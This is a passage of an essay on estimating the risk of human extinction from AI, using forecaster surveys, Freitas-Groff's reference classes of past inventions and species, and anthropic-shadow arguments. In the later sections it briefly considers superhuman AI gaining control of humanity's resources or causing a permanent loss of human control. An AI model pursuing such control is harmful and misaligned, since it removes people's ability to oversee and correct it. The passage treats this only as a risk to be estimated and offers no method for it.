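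A further survey covered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 in the median country. The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
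| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Even before 2100, the sceptics' figure for the wider set of outcomes was about 60 times their forecast of existential catastrophe. Much of the difference came from futures in which most people survive but live badly. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to cause misery on that scale by 2100, for instance through a surveillance state, while the concerned group gave 2%.

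A 30% chance of disaster is hard to reconcile with a general rule that new technologies turn out safely. The sceptics expected most of the risk to come later. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, although three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Blake similarly forecast about a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform.

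## An explicit count of past inventions

In 2023 Freitas-Groff counted past inventions that might have looked capable of killing everyone, and stated a rule for choosing the cases and a formula. None of the quoted forecasters had made such a count. These inventions are one of several reference classes that the paper collects for the risk from superhuman AGI. Freitas-Groff concluded that this risk is significant, and was not trying to show that AI is safe. The paper won a second prize of $37,500 in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Freitas-Groff describes it as a rough, non-academic exercise that depends on many judgement calls.

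### Which inventions count

Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which it seemed possible to construct a story ending in something like extinction. The aim was to find technologies that a reasonable observer at the time might have feared for this reason. Each invention is judged on the first ten or fifty years after it appears, and only human extinction counts against it.

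The paper lists the inventions it counts only in an accompanying spreadsheet, so its text does not show whether electricity and computing are among them. Whether either meets the rule for inclusion is arguable. New Yorkers in 1889 feared the overhead wires, but few can have thought that electric light would cause human extinction. An extinction scenario is easier to construct for computing, since a false warning from a computer could start a nuclear war.

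Most writers who appeal to the record use a different rule. They cite electricity because it transformed the economy, whereas Freitas-Groff would include it only if it had looked deadly. If it never looked deadly, it is unsurprising that it didn't cause human extinction, and its record provides little evidence about an invention that many experts fear.

Freitas-Groff counted the threatening inventions in three ways:

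- **Single inventions.** Each invention on the list is one case.
- **Categories.** An invention that made an earlier one obsolete belongs in the same category, so a musket and the rifle that replaced it would probably be one case.
- **An estimate from emerging technologies.** Freitas-Groff worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed as threatening.

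The third method has the advantage that nobody yet knows how the emerging technologies will turn out. Someone judging old inventions knows that none of them killed everyone, and this is hard to forget when deciding which ones looked dangerous at the time.

### The sample sizes behind the results

The paper uses the Jeffreys prior, under which n clean cases give an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1). It also gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/n), the risk per case at which a clean record would have a 1% chance of occurring. The usual threshold is 5%. The paper publishes the results of both formulas but not the counts, so the counts in the last column of this table are reconstructions.

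| Way of counting, over 50 years | Jeffreys estimate | Rate at which a clean record has a 1% chance | Implied number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | 0.61% | 5.53% | 81 |
| Categories | 5.0% | 40.1% | 9 |
| Estimate from emerging technologies | 6.33% | 48.7% | 6.9 |
| Weighted mean | 3.94% | 31.4% | |

For single inventions, n = 0.5/0.0061 − 1, or about 81. Putting 81 into the other formula gives 1 − 0.01^(1/81) = 5.53%, which matches the published figure. The other two rows pass the same check. The 6.9 is not a whole number because it comes from scaling a share rather than from a list.

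The weighted mean of 3.94% is almost the same as the plain average of the three estimates, 3.98%. Two of the three estimates come from very short lists and dominate the result. A single list of only about 12 clean cases would produce 3.94%, but Freitas-Groff found 81 threatening inventions. Averaging the three counts first and then applying the formula would give 1.5%.

Freitas-Groff does draw one conclusion that resembles an appeal to the record, which is that the risk from AI would be surprising if it were in the middle or high double digits, because so many past inventions would have looked threatening. This is a reasonable inference about a typical threatening invention if there were 81 cases. It is much weaker if there were 6.9, since even if each invention had a 30% chance of killing everyone, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of them did.

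### What drives the estimate

The choice of prior matters most. The next table applies three priors to the same counts. The last is from the person described earlier, who starts by assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per invention.

| Number of clean cases | Laplace | Jeffreys | 1 in 1,000, held as firmly as ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.61% | 0.011% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 0.053% |
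| 6.9 | 11.2% | 6.33% | 0.059% |

Reducing the count from 81 cases to 6.9 raises the Jeffreys estimate about tenfold. Replacing the Jeffreys prior with the more optimistic one lowers the estimate by a factor of 55 to 107, depending on the count. Freitas-Groff expects the published figures to be too high, partly because they don't account for humans having survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

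The paper's ten-year results show the same dependence on the prior. Their weighted mean is 3.63%, slightly below the 3.94% for fifty years. If an invention were equally dangerous in every year, a 3.63% risk over ten years would grow to about 17% over fifty. The two published figures are close because they use the same prior and nearly equal counts. The ten-year results imply 91 single inventions and 10 categories, slightly more than the fifty-year results, presumably because some inventions are less than fifty years old.

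The estimates of 0.61% per invention and 5.0% per category of inventions are fairly consistent. The 81 inventions fall into 9 categories, so the average category contains nine. If each invention carries a 0.61% risk, nine together carry about 5.4%, close to the 5.0% that Freitas-Groff gets by counting categories directly.

Anyone who applies these figures to AI has to decide whether to count it as one invention or a series. One new model looks like a single invention, but companies release new models every few months, and people who worry about extinction mean the whole series, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Freitas-Groff faced a similar problem when extrapolating from accidents with existing AI systems. Treating every AI company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk gave an estimate ten to a hundred times higher than treating the invention of superhuman AI as one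 event.

Restricting the sample to threatening inventions also raises the estimate, because it leaves fewer cases. A list of 1,000 assorted inventions would give a Jeffreys estimate of 0.05%, but most of those inventions would be harmless, so the low figure would be weak evidence about AI. The restriction makes the comparison fairer but makes the sample depend on what one person finds threatening. Freitas-Groff's two attempts to apply that standard to single technologies produced counts of 81 and 6.9 cases.

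### Other reference classes

Freitas-Groff calculated the risk of extinction over fifty years from four other classes as well.

| Reference class | Range | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in products | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
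| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The row for existing AI systems contains a mistake, because the average it gives is higher than the largest value. Freitas-Groff puts little trust in that class anyway, since AI accidents have killed too few people to support an extrapolation to eight billion deaths.

For the class of more capable species, Freitas-Groff starts with humans, whose arrival was soon followed by the extinction of about half of all species of very large animals. Other great apes have apparently caused no extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides this 50% by eight, the number of living great ape species, to get 6.25%, and by about 450, the number of primate species, to get 0.11%. The result depends on what counts as a case, just as it does for inventions. Because humans took thousands of years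 to do this damage, Freitas-Groff also adjusts for speed, giving equal weight to the possibilities that AI would need as long and that it would need less than fifty years.

In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the largest animals went extinct, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this to the worry that powerful AI might arrive too fast for people to adapt. If the comparison is sound, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that gradual change is safer, but it also shows how much their optimism depends on the change being gradual.

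The known extinction threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Their mean is 0.00539%, or about 1 in 19,000, which is some 700 times lower than the mean for threatening inventions. Freitas-Groff puts the chance that nuclear war ends human life or causes a permanent collapse at 1 in 2 million a year, using an estimate from a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Over fifty years that is 0.0025%, while even the longest list of inventions gives 0.61%, more than 200 times as much. The foundation's figure is uncertain, and the experts in the 2022 tournament were far more worried about nuclear war. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the estimate from counting inventions mainly reflects its prior. Freitas-Groff thinks the known threats probably understate the danger from AI, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something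 that pursues a goal.

In the overall average, Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of more capable species, then to the known threats, and far less to everything else. Past inventions get little weight, even though the paper calls them perhaps the most obvious class for superhuman AI. AI is clearly an invention, but past inventions don't give an informative estimate of extinction risk because none has caused an extinction.

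The overall result also depends on the averaging method. The arithmetic mean is 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which gives much more weight to very small values, is 0.032%, over a hundred times lower. Freitas-Groff reports both, along with a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction caused by AGI by 2070.

Past inventions support a much higher probability that AI will transform the world than that it will cause extinction. No invention has killed everyone, but some have changed society as deeply as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. Applying the same prior to these, Freitas-Groff estimates a 1.25% to 17.8% chance that a major invention is transformative, with a weighted mean of 13.67%. Freitas-Groff also uses animals and human organisations to estimate how much a more capable agent takes over. Combining these classes gives an estimate that superhuman AI would control between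 5% and 60% of the resources humans now have. This might be harmless if people directed the AI, but it might also include a permanent loss of human control, which an argument about extinction alone leaves out.

### The defence against reference-class tennis

Freitas-Groff argues that a reference class should begin a discussion, not end it, and encourages forecasters to adjust their starting figure using arguments about AI itself. This was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had complained that people use the method to shut down objections. Freitas-Groff concedes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", and the wide differences among these classes might seem to support the critics.

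Another point in the collection's defence is that only one of its classes for extinction, the large animals that died out after humans arrived, suggests a risk in the middle or high double digits. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not therefore has to rely on that comparison or on an argument specific to AI. The figure for product defects reaches 58.5%, but that is the share of car models subject to a recall, which is a poor comparison for extinction.

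Freitas-Groff adds that respected research on other risks uses the same approach. For example, Toby Ord used several reference classes to estimate the danger from natural disasters, and other researchers have used past biological attacks to estimate the danger from future ones. These examples give only limited support for applying the approach to AI. Researchers could extrapolate from smaller asteroid impacts and biological attacks, but nobody has yet lost control of a superhuman AI on a small scale.

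The range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so it doesn't show which group is right or give either one a reason to change its estimate.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

None of these choices removes the problem of observer selection, which is that nobody would be left to record an extinction. Some researchers conclude that a clean record at this threshold is worthless as evidence, while others conclude that it is as good as any other record. Their debate has mostly been about natural disasters.

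In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. Even if a catastrophe sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom instead based their estimate on when Earth formed. If catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached them. Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such events happen at most about once in a billion years.

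Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the historical record systematically understates the frequency of disasters that would leave no observers. If each generation had a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone, any generation that exists would descend from survivors, most of whom had faced no eruption. Its geologists would find traces of an eruption in about one past generation in 11, so the true rate would be 5.5 times the rate they observed.

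In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects this reasoning because it assumes the geologists already know the true rate. If they don't, their own survival is evidence about it. With a 50% chance of an eruption per generation, the chance that people survive 20 generations is about 1 in 156,000. With a 1 in 11 chance, it is about 18%. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, which exactly cancels the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so the geologists should believe the rate they observe.

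Thomas supports this with a thought experiment about a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone, so when she finds people alive after a very long time, she can reasonably infer that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth can know everything she knows about the planet's history. They differ only in who is the Martian and who is the human, which is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt fatally. So if the Martian's inference from human survival is reasonable, the person on Earth can make it too.

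This argument is persuasive, but not everyone accepts it. Thomas admits that it relies on a disputed principle about matching one's beliefs to known chances, even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow against several objections, including one based on the self-indication assumption, the idea that a person's own existence is evidence for possibilities that contain more observers.

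In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* to calculate that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They then tested how far observer selection could distort this bound. In one model, early humans became capable of studying their own past through a single chance event. Even if that event was extremely unlikely, the limits on the risk changed by less than a factor of two. Humanity's long history is still evidence against a high risk, because if extinction were very likely, the few species that managed to develop science would have done so unusually quickly and would look back on a short history.

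Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found one exception, which arises if developing science always takes a fixed time, such as 195,000 years. Every species that studies its past would then find at least that much history, however dangerous its world is, so almost all of the human record would be uninformative. They think a fixed time is implausible because chance affects nearly every biological and cultural process.

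Their reasoning also applies to inventions. Someone in 1850 could have made a list of threatening inventions with fewer than 81 entries. If each invention had been very likely to kill everyone, most of the people who ever made such a list would have made it early, with few entries. A long list is therefore some evidence that the average danger was low, even though no list could include an invention that killed everyone.

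How much this dispute matters depends on the prior. If survival were no evidence, someone using the Jeffreys prior would stay at an estimate of 50% after 81 inventions, instead of falling to 0.61%. Someone who began at 1 in 1,000 would stay there, instead of falling to about 1 in 9,000. The second person's estimate is low either way, but if survival is no evidence, none of their confidence comes from history.

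Even if Thomas is right, a long period of survival is reassuring only about the dangers people faced during it. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters caused by new technologies from their limit, as do Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The 200,000 years of human survival that Freitas-Groff mentions are therefore a weaker reason for a lower estimate than they seem, because almost all of them passed before anyone had a technology that could threaten the species. These limits may not hold even for natural disasters today. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report the risk researcher Baum's warning that they ignore how such disasters might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A volcanic winter that bands of hunter-gatherers survived could do much more damage to people who depend on global trade for food.
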